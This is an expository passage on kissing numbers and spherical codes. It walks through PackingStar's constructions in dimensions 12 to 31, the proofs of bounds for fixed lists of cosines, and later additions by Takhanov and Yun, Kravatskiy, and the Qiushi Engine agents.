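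The 72 vectors form 36 opposite pairs, which we can divide into nine sets of four mutually perpendicular pairs. Each set then has eight vectors. The 126 vectors form 63 opposite pairs, which divide into nine sets of seven perpendicular pairs, or 14 vectors. There are 960 ways to divide the 126 vectors like this. Now match the nine sets in dimension 6 with the nine in dimension 7. For every x in a six-dimensional set and every y in its partner, take the vector

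(x, y)/√2.

This gives 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 vectors. The cosine between two of them is the average of the cosine between their x parts and the cosine between their y parts:

- If both parts differ, each contributes at most 1/2, so the average is at most 1/2.
- If only one part differs, the two different vectors come from the same set, so their cosine is 0 or −1. The average is at most (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

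Each of the 1,008 spheres touches 98 of the others. Keeping x and replacing y by a perpendicular vector from the same set gives 12 contacts, and keeping y and replacing x in the same way gives 6. The remaining 80 come from changing both parts. x has cosine 1/2 with 20 of the 72 vectors, and for each of these, y has cosine 1/2 with four vectors in the partner set.

Vectors that lie wholly in one of the two parts can also be added. A vector (z, 0) has cosine (z·x)/√2 with (x, y)/√2, so it fits if z is at least 45 degrees from each of the 72 vectors. In the six-dimensional part, 54 such vectors fit, and in the seven-dimensional part, 84 fit. With suitable coordinates, the 84 are the vectors with two entries ±1 and five entries 0. The total is 1,008 + 54 + 84 = 1,146. Each sphere in the full arrangement touches between 100 and 122 others.

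PackingStar also found a version in which none of the 1,008 vectors has its opposite in the arrangement. The 72 vectors divide into eight sets of nine, each made of three equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. Two different vectors in a set have cosine 0 or −1/2, so the argument above still works. This version uses only eight of the nine seven-dimensional sets, and the count is again 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008. The opposite of (x, y) would be in the arrangement only if −x and −y came from partner sets, but −y is in the same set as y, while −x is in a different set from x. The lowest cosine among the 1,008 vectors is therefore (−1/2 − 1)/2 = −3/4 instead of −1. The other 138 vectors still come in opposite pairs.

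The same recipe reproduces several well-known arrangements:

| Dimension | Split | Combined vectors | Added vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 + 4 | 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 | 24 + 24 | 240 |
| 12 | 6 + 6 | 5 × 12 × 12 = 720 | 60 + 60 | 840 |
| 13 | 6 + 7 | 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 | 54 + 84 | 1,146 |
| 14 | 7 + 7 | 9 × 14 × 14 = 1,764 | 84 + 84 | 1,932 |
| 16 | 8 + 8 | 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 | 240 + 240 | 4,320 |

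In November 2025, every total here matched the best known lower bound except the one in dimension 13. Dimension 13 is also the only row with two unequal parts. Ma and colleagues looked for larger sets to use in the seven-dimensional part and found none.

In dimension 14, PackingStar found more than 6,000 different arrangements of 1,932 spheres, each tying Ganzhinov's 2022 record. The recipe makes this large number less surprising, because it leaves open which sets to match and which extra vectors to add. But it does not account for all arrangements that split into two parts in this way. Many of the new arrangements also contain the cosine −3/4, like the partly non-antipodal version in dimension 13.

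### What wider spacing means

PackingStar's records for K(n, α) are for cosine limits of α = 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, or angles of at least 70.5, 75.5 and 78.5 degrees. These values come from the question of how many spheres can touch several central spheres at once.

Suppose two balls of radius 1 touch each other, and a third ball of the same size touches both. The three centres form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, so the third centre is √3 away from the point where the first two balls meet. The centres of all balls that touch both therefore lie on a circle of radius √3 around that point. If the angle between two of these centres, seen from that point, has cosine c, the squared distance between them is 2 × 3 × (1 − c). This has to be at least 4 because the balls can't overlap, so c is at most 1/3 and the angle is at least about 70.5 degrees. Five such angles fit in a full turn,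 with about 7 degrees to spare, so K(2, 1/3) = 5.

The ring is two-dimensional, although the balls are three-dimensional. In general, K(n, 1/3) is the maximum number of spheres in n + 1 dimensions that can touch both of two touching spheres. K(n, 1/4) is the maximum number in n + 2 dimensions that can touch three mutually touching spheres, and K(n, 1/5) is the maximum number in n + 3 dimensions that can touch four mutually touching spheres.

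| Dimension | Largest cosine | Previous lower bound | New lower bound | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1/3 | 240 | 252 | 5.0 |
| 17 | 1/3 | 546 | 578 | 5.9 |
| 18 | 1/3 | 672 | 704 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 1/4 | 79 | 81 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 378 | 405 | 7.1 |
| 21 | 1/4 | 554 | 567 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 1/5 | 338 | 352 | 4.1 |

These gains are proportionally larger than those for ordinary kissing numbers, where only dimension 31 gained more than 1 percent. But far fewer people have worked on these problems than on the kissing problem. The previous bounds of 378, 546 and 338 come from a 2001 book by Ericson and Zinoviev, and 554 comes from a paper they published in 1995. The previous bound of 240 in dimension 14 comes from a 2024 paper by Ganzhinov and Östergård.

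A separate reference list, Cohn's *Table of spherical codes* (2024), records the best known arrangements for these problems, with up to 1,024 vectors in up to 32 dimensions. It was the source of the 79 in dimension 12. All seven new bounds fall within its range, but the 1,146 vectors in dimension 13 exceed its limit.

### The 81 vectors in dimension 12

PackingStar's most symmetric arrangement in dimension 12 combines two small ones, an equilateral triangle and a set of 27 vectors in six dimensions named after the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

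The 27 vectors are built from three mutually perpendicular planes. Each plane contains the same equilateral triangle, centred at the origin with its corners at distance 1, and the opposite triangle, obtained by reversing the sign of each corner. Each vector uses one of the ordered pairs of planes (1, 2), (2, 3) or (3, 1). Its component is a corner of the triangle in the first plane of the pair, a corner of the opposite triangle in the second, and zero in the remaining plane. With three choices for the pair and three for each corner, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 vectors. Dividing each by √2 gives it length 1.

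Only two cosines occur between different vectors:

- Two vectors from the same pair of planes have the average of two numbers, each of which is 1 or −1/2. They are not both 1, so the cosine is 1/4 or −1/2.
- Two vectors from different pairs of planes have one plane in common. One has a corner of the triangle there and the other a corner of the opposite triangle. The cosine between those corners is −1 or 1/2, and halving it gives −1/2 or 1/4.

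Together with their opposites, these 27 vectors are the 54 that fit in the six-dimensional part of the arrangement in dimension 13.

To combine a Schläfli vector x with a corner t of a triangle, multiply each of the six coordinates of x by each of the two coordinates of t. The result has 12 coordinates and length 1. The cosine between two such vectors is the cosine between the x's times the cosine between the t's:

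| Cosine between the Schläfli vectors | Same corner | Different corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same vector) | – | −1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The cosine between any two of the 27 × 3 = 81 vectors is therefore −1/2, −1/8 or 1/4. Each vector has cosine 1/4 with 36 others, −1/8 with 32 and −1/2 with 12.

This arrangement has 311,040 symmetries, counting both rotations and reflections, and they can take any of its vectors to any other. PackingStar found it among at least 31 different arrangements of 81 vectors. In all of them, each vector has the same number of other vectors at each cosine, but most of the arrangements have much less symmetry than this one.

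No arrangement of this type contains an opposite pair, because −1 is not among the cosines. The Schläfli vectors also combine such regularity with a lack of opposite pairs, and mathematicians knew of them long before anyone used computers to search for arrangements. This example is therefore less of a challenge than Ma and colleagues' description in February suggests. They wrote that some of their arrangements "fundamentally challenge long-held antipodal paradigms", and that such regularity without opposite pairs appears to be rare.

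### The 252 and 578 vectors

In dimension 14, one version of the new arrangement splits the 14 coordinates into two groups of seven and again uses the division of 126 vectors into nine sets of 14.

The first 56 vectors use only the first group. Each has ±1/√3 in three of the seven positions and zeros elsewhere. The seven triples of positions are chosen so that any two share exactly one position, for example 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713. Each triple allows eight sign choices, which gives 7 × 8 = 56 vectors. Two vectors from different triples have cosine ±1/3. Two vectors from the same triple differ in at least one sign, so their cosine is at most 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

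The other 196 use both groups. Assign one of the nine sets to each of the seven positions in the first group, leaving two sets unused. For position i and each y in its set, take the two vectors with ±1/√3 in position i and √(2/3)·y in the second group. This makes 7 × 2 × 14 = 196, for a total of 252. Their cosines are also at most 1/3:

- With the first 56 vectors, the cosine is 0 or ±1/3, since they share at most one nonzero position in the first group and none in the second.
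- For the same position and the same y, the signs are opposite, so the cosine is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3.
- For the same position and different y's, the second group contributes at most 0, so the cosine is at most 1/3.
- For different positions, only the second group contributes, at most 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Ma and colleagues call this Cohn's construction. Seven of the nine sets can be assigned to the seven positions in 181,440 ways, but these give only three different arrangements, up to symmetry. PackingStar also found arrangements of 252 vectors that contain some vectors without their opposites and do not come from this construction.

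The 578 vectors in dimension 17 are two copies of a 288-vector arrangement plus two extra vectors. The 288 vectors lie in 16 dimensions and have pairwise cosine at most 1/4. Cohn's group built them from the Nordstrom–Robinson code for its 2011 block. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, proved that 288 is the maximum for this cosine limit in 16 dimensions, and that the optimal arrangement is unique up to rotation and reflection.

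Let A and B be two copies of the arrangement. Put one copy slightly above the middle of the 17-dimensional sphere and the other slightly below:

(√(8/9)·a, 1/3) and (√(8/9)·b, −1/3).

Then add the two poles, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The largest cosines are:

| Two vectors | Largest cosine |
|---|---|
| both from A, or both from B | 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9 = 1/3 |
| one from A, one from B | 8/9 × 1/2 − 1/9 = 1/3 |
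| a pole and a vector on its side | 1/3 |

The middle row requires every vector of A to have cosine at most 1/2 with every vector of B, which means the two copies together must form an ordinary kissing arrangement of 576 spheres in dimension 16. The known arrangement of 4,320 spheres contains disjoint copies of the 288 vectors, so any two of them meet this requirement. PackingStar found four different versions.

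The decomposition is weak evidence that 578 is the largest possible number, although Ma and colleagues took it as strong evidence in February. An arrangement built from optimal layers need not be optimal. For example, the laminated arrangement in dimension 25 had the optimal Leech arrangement as its middle layer, but a larger arrangement was later found.

### Proofs for a fixed list of cosines

For four of the seven records, 81, 405, 567 and 352, Ma and colleagues prove that no larger arrangement uses the same list of cosines. The proof for the first three is short. All of them have the cosines −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4, so consider the polynomial that is zero at exactly these values:

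p(t) = (t − 1/4)(t + 1/8)(t + 1/2) = t³ + (3/8)t² − (3/32)t − 1/64.

Delsarte's bound is p(1) divided by the constant term of p, which is the average of p(x·y) when x stays fixed and y ranges over the whole sphere. The averages of t and t³ are zero, since positive and negative values cancel. The average of t² is 1/n, because the squares of the n coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. The constant term is therefore

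3/(8n) − 1/64 = (24 − n)/(64n).

Since p(1) = 3/4 × 9/8 × 3/2 = 81/64, an arrangement with these cosines has at most

81n/(24 − n)

vectors. The method also requires the other coefficients of p, in terms of Gegenbauer polynomials, not to be negative, which holds in every dimension from 2 to 23. The bound is 81 in dimension 12, 405 in dimension 20 and 567 in dimension 21.

For the 352 vectors in dimension 22, the cosines are −1, −1/5 and 1/5. The polynomial (t + 1)(t² − 1/25) equals 48/25 at t = 1 and has average 1/22 − 1/25 = 3/550. Dividing the first value by the second gives exactly 352. Ma and colleagues also computed bounds for all four cases by semidefinite programming with triples of vectors. These bounds agree with the four numbers to within 10⁻¹⁷.

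These proofs do not settle K(12, 1/4) or the other generalized kissing numbers. Delsarte's method requires p to be zero or negative at every cosine that occurs, but p is positive between −1/2 and −1/8 (at −1/4 it equals 1/64). An arrangement with cosines in that interval could therefore have more than 81 vectors in dimension 12. The proof also covers cosines outside the original list if they lie from −1 to −1/2 or from −1/8 to 1/4, where p is never positive. An arrangement with more than 81 vectors would therefore have to include at least one angle strictly between 97.2 and 120 degrees.

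Squaring two of the factors removes the restriction. The polynomial

(t + 1/2)²(t + 1/8)²(t − 1/4)

is never positive for t up to 1/4, so the bound it gives applies to every arrangement with this spacing. The price is a weaker bound in most dimensions:

| Dimension | Vectors in the arrangement | Bound from p | Bound from the squared polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 81 | 81 | 168 |
| 20 | 405 | 405 | 646 |
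| 21 | 567 | 567 | 758 |
| 22 | 891 | 891 | 891 |

In dimensions 12, 20 and 21, this polynomial leaves a lot of room for larger arrangements, though other polynomials may do better. There is also a hint that a larger arrangement exists in dimension 12. One table in the September version marks the 81-vector arrangement as not optimal for its largest cosine, which would mean that K(12, 1/4) is greater than 81.

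The last row lists an older arrangement. For any three spheres in the Leech arrangement that all touch one another, exactly 891 other spheres touch all three. This gives 891 vectors in dimension 22 with cosine at most 1/4 between any two. *Uniqueness of the (22,891,1/4) spherical code* (Cohn and Kumar, 2007) gave a new proof that this is the only arrangement of its size with this spacing.

Three of PackingStar's records are inside the arrangement of 891 vectors. Of the 891, 567 lie in a common 21-dimensional space, 405 of those 567 lie in a 20-dimensional space, and 81 of those 405 lie in a 12-dimensional space. The 27 Schläfli vectors are among the 81. So the records of 405 and 567 could have come from slicing a known arrangement, the method Leech used in 1967. Apparently, either nobody had looked at these slices or nobody had compared them with the table.

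### What people built from the patterns

It is unclear whether the 352 vectors in dimension 22 count as a PackingStar discovery. In the February version, Ma and colleagues marked them as a human construction inspired by the system's results. In September they marked them as found by PackingStar, but explained that mathematicians already knew the arrangement in another form, as 176 lines that all make the same angle with one another. Each line gives two opposite unit vectors. The new observation was that 352 beats the previous bound of 338. If we exclude this bound because people found the arrangement, the September total falls from 15 bounds to 14.

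People also built an arrangement of 867 vectors in dimension 18. That number equals 3 × 288 + 3, and a three-layer version of the construction in dimension 17 produces exactly as many. Take three disjoint copies of the 288 vectors and tilt each towards a different corner t of an equilateral triangle in the two extra dimensions:

(√(6/7)·a, √(1/7)·t).

Two vectors in the same layer have cosine at most 6/7 × 1/4 + 1/7 = 5/14, and two in different layers have cosine at most 6/7 × 1/2 − 1/14 = 5/14. The three vectors (0, −t) also fit. The smallest angle is 69.1 degrees, but K(18, 1/3) requires at least 70.5 degrees, so this arrangement does not conflict with the lower bound of 704 for K(18, 1/3).

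Ma and colleagues proved by an exhaustive computer search that at most 12 copies of the 288 vectors can be disjoint within the 16-dimensional kissing arrangement. Its 4,320 vectors therefore can't be divided into 15 copies, even though 4,320 = 15 × 288. The 864 vectors left over from 12 disjoint copies always form 27 sets of 32, and these sets are related to each other in the same pattern as the 27 Schläfli vectors.

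The slices of the 891-vector arrangement led Ma and colleagues to a more general method, which they call genealogy. It starts from a known arrangement, looks for smaller subspaces that contain many of its vectors, and fills any gaps in the resulting slices. The search for subspaces is separate from PackingStar's game and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects the best candidates. In addition to the 15 bounds, the method gave 25 lower bounds in dimensions 13 to 22 for less common limits on the cosine. For example, the bound for a limit of 3/8 in dimension 18 rose from 869 to 1,155, while the bound for a limit of 2/5 in dimension 16 rose only from 769 to 771.

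The largest of the human constructions has 142,155 vectors in dimension 78, with cosine at most 1/4. It comes from Fi₂₂, one of the 26 sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. The 891-vector arrangement has a closely related group of symmetries, and it contains 693 copies of the Schläfli arrangement. Ma and colleagues guessed that Fi₂₂ might have an arrangement of its own, made of 3,510 overlapping copies of the 891 vectors. By their count, each vector would lie in 22 of the copies, so the total would be

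3,510 × 891/22 = 142,155.

They then found that Fi₂₂ does act on a set of this size, and that the set can be realised as unit vectors in 78 dimensions. The cosines between different vectors are −1/2, −5/16, −1/8, 1/16 and 1/4, and each vector has cosine −1/2 with exactly 154 others.

The proof of optimality here needs an extra condition, that every vector has cosine −1/2 with at least 154 others. No arrangement that meets this condition and uses only these five cosines has more than 142,155 vectors. Without these restrictions, Ma and colleagues found that the arrangement has gaps wide enough for another vector, so K(78, 1/4) is greater than 142,155.

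## Spheres added to PackingStar's arrangements in September 2026

Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–29 and 31*, added 13 spheres across six of PackingStar's seven arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31 by shifting some of the existing spheres, without removing any. Their revised version of 23 September, retitled to cover dimensions 25–31, adds two more in dimension 30.

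| Dimension | PackingStar | Added | New lower bound | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,056 | 2 | 197,058 | lifted spheres, to a lower height |
| 26 | 198,550 | 2 | 198,552 | lifted and auxiliary spheres, as one piece |
| 27 | 200,044 | 2 | 200,046 | lifted and auxiliary spheres, as one piece |
| 28 | 204,520 | 2 | 204,522 | lifted and auxiliary spheres, as one piece |
| 29 | 209,496 | 1 | 209,497 | lifted and auxiliary spheres, as one piece |
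| 30 | 220,440 | 2 | 220,442 | lifted spheres, by two rotations |
| 31 | 238,350 | 4 | 238,354 | lifted spheres, in the extra coordinates only |

Fifteen spheres are few compared with the 7,422 that PackingStar had added to the bounds of 2016, but they show that a larger arrangement exists in 25 dimensions than the one Ma and colleagues had thought might be the largest possible.

Takhanov and Yun, of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan, had already worked with Assylbekov to raise the record in dimension 12 to 841 spheres. Their arrangement can be understood as an 840-sphere arrangement deformed to make room for one more.

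### The slack between lifted and unlifted spheres

Unlifted vectors are at least 65.9 degrees from lifted ones (cosine at most 1/√6) and perpendicular to auxiliary ones. The lifted and auxiliary spheres can therefore rotate as one rigid piece.

Such a rotation doesn't change the cosines within the piece or among the unlifted spheres. Only mixed pairs, with one sphere from each part, can move closer together. These pairs are at least 5.9 degrees farther apart than required, so any rotation that moves each sphere by at most that much is safe. Larger rotations may also be safe, but the mixed pairs would need checking.

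Turning part of an arrangement can make room for another sphere. For example, four coins can touch a central coin of the same size at 0, 60, 150 and 250 degrees. The widest gap, from 250 to 360 degrees, is 110 degrees, but a fifth coin needs a gap of at least 120. Turning the coins at 150 and 250 degrees back together by 30 degrees moves them to 120 and 220. The gap from 220 to 360 degrees is then 140 degrees, so a fifth coin fits.

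### Two more spheres in dimension 25

Takhanov and Yun found no such rotation in dimension 25. They changed the height of the lifted spheres instead. PackingStar's arrangement replaces each vector u of its 496-vector block by two copies at height 1/√3 above and below the Leech layer. With a variable height h between 0 and 1, the copies are

(√(1 − h²)·u, h) and (√(1 − h²)·u, −h).

Both still have length 1. Two different vectors in the block have cosine at most 1/4, which gives these limits:

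| Two vectors | Largest possible cosine | At most 1/2 when |
|---|---|---|
| one lifted, one unlifted | √(1 − h²)/2 | always |
| two copies of the same u | 1 − 2h² | h ≥ 1/2 |
| different u, same side | (1 − h²)/4 + h² = 1/4 + 3h²/4 | h ≤ 1/√3 |
| different u, opposite sides | (1 − h²)/4 − h² | always |

The arrangement is therefore valid for any height from 1/2 to 1/√3 (about 0.577). PackingStar's arrangement uses the maximum height, at which lifted spheres on the same side can touch.

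The two poles, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are the only vectors that lie wholly in the extra dimension. They are perpendicular to the unlifted vectors and opposite to each other. A pole's cosine with a lifted vector on the same side is h, so the poles fit only if h is at most 1/2, which leaves h = 1/2 as the only possible height.

Each upper copy then sits 30 degrees above the Leech layer and its partner 30 degrees below. The path from one pole to the other through both copies has three steps of 60 degrees, so each of the four spheres touches the next. At PackingStar's height, the lifted spheres are only 54.7 degrees from the nearer pole, so a sphere placed there would overlap them.

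The new arrangement has 196,560 − 496 = 196,064 unlifted spheres, 2 × 496 = 992 lifted ones and the two poles:

196,064 + 992 + 2 = 197,058.

This refutes the conjecture about dimension 25 but leaves the one about the size of the block open.

Given the block, the refutation requires only arithmetic and no search, and it works for a block of any size. Adding the poles in 2011 would have raised the record from 197,040 to 197,042, and in 2016 from 197,048 to 197,050. PackingStar's game could not have found the poles because it searched for blocks of Leech vectors and did not vary the height at which the construction lifts them.

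Yang and colleagues obtain the same arrangement from a more general theorem, which lifts any number of disjoint blocks along opposite pairs at height 1/2. In higher dimensions, lifting along other sets of directions gives more spheres. In dimension 26, for example, the hexagon of directions contains three opposite pairs, which would give 196,560 + 3 × 496 + 6 = 198,054 spheres, while lifting along two triangles gives 198,550.

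The arrangement of 197,058 spheres is also loose. At height 1/2, the cosine between any two lifted vectors on the same side is at most 7/16, so their spheres no longer touch. Each of the 496 pairs can shift sideways by about 2.4 degrees, independently of the others, while its two spheres keep touching each other and the poles.

### A joint search in dimensions 26 to 29

Lowering the lifted spheres does not work for blocks lifted along triangles. Two copies of the same vector lean in directions 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is (1 − h²) − h²/2 = 1 − 3h²/2. This is at most 1/2 only if h is at least 1/√3, which is also the greatest height that the other vectors in the block allow. The height must therefore be exactly 1/√3, and the simplest remaining movement is a rotation.

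Takhanov and Yun searched simultaneously for a rotation and for the position of a new sphere. They tried to minimize the largest cosine between the new vector and any existing one, while requiring the rotation to keep every mixed pair at a cosine of at most 1/2. If the largest cosine is 1/2 or less, the extra sphere is valid, even if a smaller value is possible.

A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, and a point on the sphere has n − 1. In dimension 26 there are therefore 325 + 25 = 350 unknowns, far fewer than in a search that moves each of the 198,550 spheres separately. But there are many constraints, with about 3.8 billion mixed pairs in dimension 29.

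The method is called sequential linear programming. At each iteration, the program replaces the cosines with linear approximations that are accurate near the current position and solves this simpler problem. It limits the step size so that the approximations remain good, then repeats from the new position.

After finding a first free spot, Takhanov and Yun kept the rotation fixed and tested whether the opposite point was also free. A triangle of directions does not contain the opposites of its corners, so spheres lifted along triangles do not come in opposite pairs, and the point opposite a free one may not be free. The opposite point was free in dimensions 26, 27 and 28, but they added only one sphere in dimension 29.

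| Dimension | Unknowns in the search | Spheres added | Smallest angle between a new sphere and an old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 350 | 2 | 61.0° |
| 27 | 377 | 2 | 62.7° |
| 28 | 405 | 2 | 62.4° |
| 29 | 434 | 1 | 60.6° |

The new spheres touch none of their neighbors and can move within their gaps, but the rotations use up almost all the slack between the rotated piece and the unlifted spheres. In all four dimensions, the largest cosine between these two groups is above 0.4999997, so some pairs with one sphere from each group are nearly 6 degrees closer together than before.

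### Two rotations in dimension 30

The first version of the paper reports that the same search failed in dimension 30, but says that more flexible deformations or a different choice of blocks might succeed. The revised version succeeds with a more flexible deformation.

In dimension 30, PackingStar's auxiliary spheres touch some of the lifted spheres. Takhanov and Yun kept the auxiliary and unlifted spheres fixed and applied two rotations to the lifted spheres alone, whereas they had previously rotated the auxiliary and lifted spheres together.

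The first rotates the lifting directions relative to the auxiliary vectors, acting only on the six extra coordinates. Takhanov and Yun collected rotations that increase the smallest angle between a lifting direction and an auxiliary vector from 30 degrees to as much as 38.3, and started each run of the search from one of these rotations. In these starting arrangements, lifted and auxiliary spheres no longer touch.

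The second rotation turns the lifted spheres in all 30 dimensions. It can move a vector by as much as 14.9 degrees, well beyond the 5.9 degrees that are safe for every pair of a lifted and an unlifted sphere. There are about 6.6 billion such pairs, but a short lemma shows that most of them cannot overlap.

Suppose a lifted vector comes from a Leech vector s, and u is an unlifted vector. If s and u have cosine at most 1/4, the lifted vector starts at least 78.2 degrees from u, and moving it 14.9 degrees cannot bring it within 60 degrees of u. Only pairs where s and u have cosine 1/2 therefore need checking. Each Leech vector has that cosine with 4,600 others, so there are at most 164 million such pairs.

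The new sphere is at least 60.8 degrees from every other, and its opposite fits as well. That raises the bound to 220,442.

### Four spheres over deep holes in dimension 31

Rotating the lifted and auxiliary spheres together did not help in dimension 31 either. There, Takhanov and Yun used the geometry of the auxiliary spheres to choose where to place new ones.

The 126 auxiliary vectors form an arrangement in seven dimensions called the E7 root system. Its deep holes are the points on the seven-dimensional unit sphere that are farthest from all 126 vectors. There are 56 of them, in 28 opposite pairs, and each has cosine 1/√3 with its nearest auxiliary vectors, an angle of 54.7 degrees. A sphere placed exactly at a deep hole v would therefore overlap some auxiliary spheres. Tilting it by 30 degrees into the 24 Leech coordinates solves this. The candidates are

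(u/2, (√3/2)·v) and (−u/2, (√3/2)·v),

where u is any unit vector in 24 dimensions, not necessarily a Leech vector. Most of the conditions then hold automatically:

- With an auxiliary vector, the cosine is at most √3/2 × 1/√3 = 1/2.
- With an unlifted vector, it is half the cosine of two unit vectors, so at most 1/2.
- The two candidates over the same hole have cosine −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2.
- Different holes have cosine at most 1/3, so candidates over them have cosine at most 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2.

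If nothing else were in the way, all 56 holes could take two spheres each, for a total of 112. The lifted spheres are the obstacle. A sphere lifted from the Leech vector s in direction t has cosine at most

|s·u|/√6 + (t·v)/2

with the two candidates. When t points well away from the hole, this is small whatever u is. When t is close to the hole, u has to avoid all 496 vectors of the block lifted along t. If t·v = 1/2, for example, u must be at least 52.2 degrees from every vector in that block and from its opposite.

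Rotating the lifting directions in the seven extra coordinates changes which of them come close to a hole. It doesn't change the cosines between lifted and unlifted vectors, because the unlifted vectors are zero in those coordinates. The directions only have to stay at least 30 degrees from the auxiliary vectors.

The search looked for a single rotation that works for as many holes as possible, with a separate u for each hole. It found one that works for two opposite holes. Placing two spheres over each hole adds four in total, which raises the bound to 238,354.

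### Certifying the numerical results

Many pairs of spheres in these arrangements touch, so the cosine of the angle between their centers is exactly 1/2. Rounded arithmetic cannot confirm that such a cosine is at most 1/2, because even a tiny error could push it above 1/2. Takhanov and Yun do not rely on rounded values for these pairs. The construction gives the bound exactly, and an exact rotation preserves it.

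Only pairs that the rotation brings closer together and some pairs involving new spheres need numerical checks. Their cosines are strictly below 1/2. The narrowest margin in dimensions 26 to 29 is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, in dimension 26, which is large compared with the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, which carries about 16 digits.

A rotation matrix stored with rounded entries is not exactly a rotation, so applying it would slightly change the lengths and cosines that are assumed fixed in the proof. The certificate in dimension 31 therefore corrects for the difference between the stored matrix and a true rotation. It keeps the Leech coordinates as whole numbers and replaces each uncertain quantity with an interval whose endpoints are fractions, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the true value must lie inside. This gives an upper bound of 0.49987 for the cosine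 between lifted and auxiliary spheres, and 0.49939 for the cosine between lifted and new ones.

Takhanov and Yun have published the new vectors and rotation matrices, so others can repeat the checks without running the search. Dimension 25 needs no numerical certificate because its height is exactly 1/2.

### Why a failed search does not rule out more room

The search for a joint rotation failed in dimensions 25, 30 and 31, but moving the spheres differently made room for more in all three. In dimension 25, the successful change was to lower both layers towards the middle. This alters the cosines between the layers, so no rotation of the lifted part could have produced it. In dimensions 30 and 31, the lifted spheres had to move separately from the auxiliary ones.

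The method can miss a solution even among rotations, because it improves a starting point in small steps and can stop where no small step helps, even if a distant rotation would be better. Takhanov and Yun state that they have not proved their rotations optimal or exhausted the possible additions. After placing the new spheres in dimensions 26 to 29, they searched for room for more and found none, but they kept the rotation fixed during that search.

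A proof that no more spheres fit would have to show that, for every permitted rotation, each point of the sphere lies within 60 degrees of an existing vector. It would cover only rotations of one particular arrangement. Replacing spheres allows many more arrangements, and by 25 September Yang and colleagues had reported 197,580 spheres in dimension 25 and 201,567 in dimension 27.

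## Larger gains and the record table by December 2026

In the 2011 construction, a lifted Leech vector moves straight out of its layer, so its copies keep their original direction in the first 24 coordinates. PackingStar followed this rule, and Takhanov and Yun departed from it only by rotating all the lifted spheres together. The larger gains in dimensions 25 and 27 came from letting each sphere shift sideways as it rises, so that vectors lifted together no longer need to form a block.

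### Dimension 25: lifting a ring

Alexey Kravatskiy keeps a public code repository called KissingNumbers, with new lower bounds in dimensions 18 to 96. One of its arrangements has 197,579 spheres in dimension 25. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the arrangement leaves out 1,016 Leech vectors, puts in two lifted spheres for each, and has three more spheres besides:

196,560 − 1,016 + 2,032 + 3 = 197,579.

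No block could supply that many vectors. The limit proved in 2011 is 850.

More than half of the 1,016 vectors come from one ring, and this part can be checked by hand. Take one of the next-shortest vectors of the Leech lattice and let c be the unit vector in its direction. Exactly 552 of the shortest vectors are 52.2 degrees from c, and none is closer. Scaled to length 1, they have the form

u = √(3/8)·c + √(5/8)·s,

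where s is a unit vector perpendicular to c. Two different s's have cosine 1/5, −1/5 or −1, so two ring vectors have cosine 1/2, 1/4 or −1/4. Each ring vector has cosine 1/2 with 275 others, which makes the ring very far from a block.

Now slide every ring vector outwards until it is 65.9 degrees from c:

x = √(1/6)·c + √(5/6)·s.

This spreads the vectors out, and the largest cosine between two of them falls to 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3. Each x is then lifted to height 1/2 above and below the layer, the height at which Takhanov and Yun could add the poles. Two lifted spheres on the same side have cosine at most 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2, so they can touch but don't overlap.

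The lifted spheres must also stay clear of the Leech vectors that remain in the layer. Each u has a partner w = √(5/8)·s − √(3/8)·c, which is also a Leech vector. The 24-dimensional part of the lifted sphere is a weighted average of the two, about 0.79u + 0.21w. Every other Leech vector has cosine at most 1/2 with both u and w, so its cosine with the lifted sphere is also at most 1/2. The lifted sphere's cosine with w is about 0.41. Each lifted pair therefore displaces only its own u.

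Two of the three extra spheres are the poles. The third is c itself, in the middle of the emptied ring, where the nearest remaining sphere is 65.9 degrees away. The ring alone gives

196,560 − 552 + 1,104 + 3 = 197,115

spheres, which already beats PackingStar's 197,056 and Takhanov and Yun's 197,058 without any search. Kravatskiy's arrangement replaces another 464 Leech vectors by pairs at height 1/2, and each replacement adds one sphere.

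### One more sphere in dimension 25

Yang and colleagues raised the bound to 197,580 with Qiushi Engine, a system of AI agents that carries out searches, mathematical analysis and checking on its own. The system started from Kravatskiy's arrangement and made room at the opposite end of the ring's axis.

The 552 partners w form a second ring, around −c, and are all still in the layer. Qiushi Engine moved them together by turning their shared component, −√(3/8)·c, upwards by 5.3 degrees towards the 25th axis. This component keeps its length and the s's do not change, so the cosines within the ring stay the same. Each of the 552 spheres moves by about 3.2 degrees.

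The new sphere goes 30 degrees below the layer, at

(−(√3/2)·c, −1/2).

Before the move, the new sphere's cosine with each w would have been 0.530, slightly above the limit of 1/2. After the move, the cosine is exactly 1/2, and the new sphere touches all 552.

Two lifted spheres were still in the way. Qiushi Engine replaced them with two spheres in other positions and proved that this particular insertion needs at least two such replacements. The moves and replacements leave the count unchanged, so the new sphere brings the total to 197,580.

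That is 524 more than PackingStar's bound, and 523 of the 524 come from Kravatskiy's arrangement. PackingStar had gained 8 over the bound of 2016.

### Four triangles in dimension 27

PackingStar's arrangement in dimension 27 lifts two blocks along triangles and three along pairs. Yang and colleagues lifted four of PackingStar's own blocks along four triangles instead:

| | PackingStar | Four triangles |
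|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5 | 4 |
| Copies of each vector, by block | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
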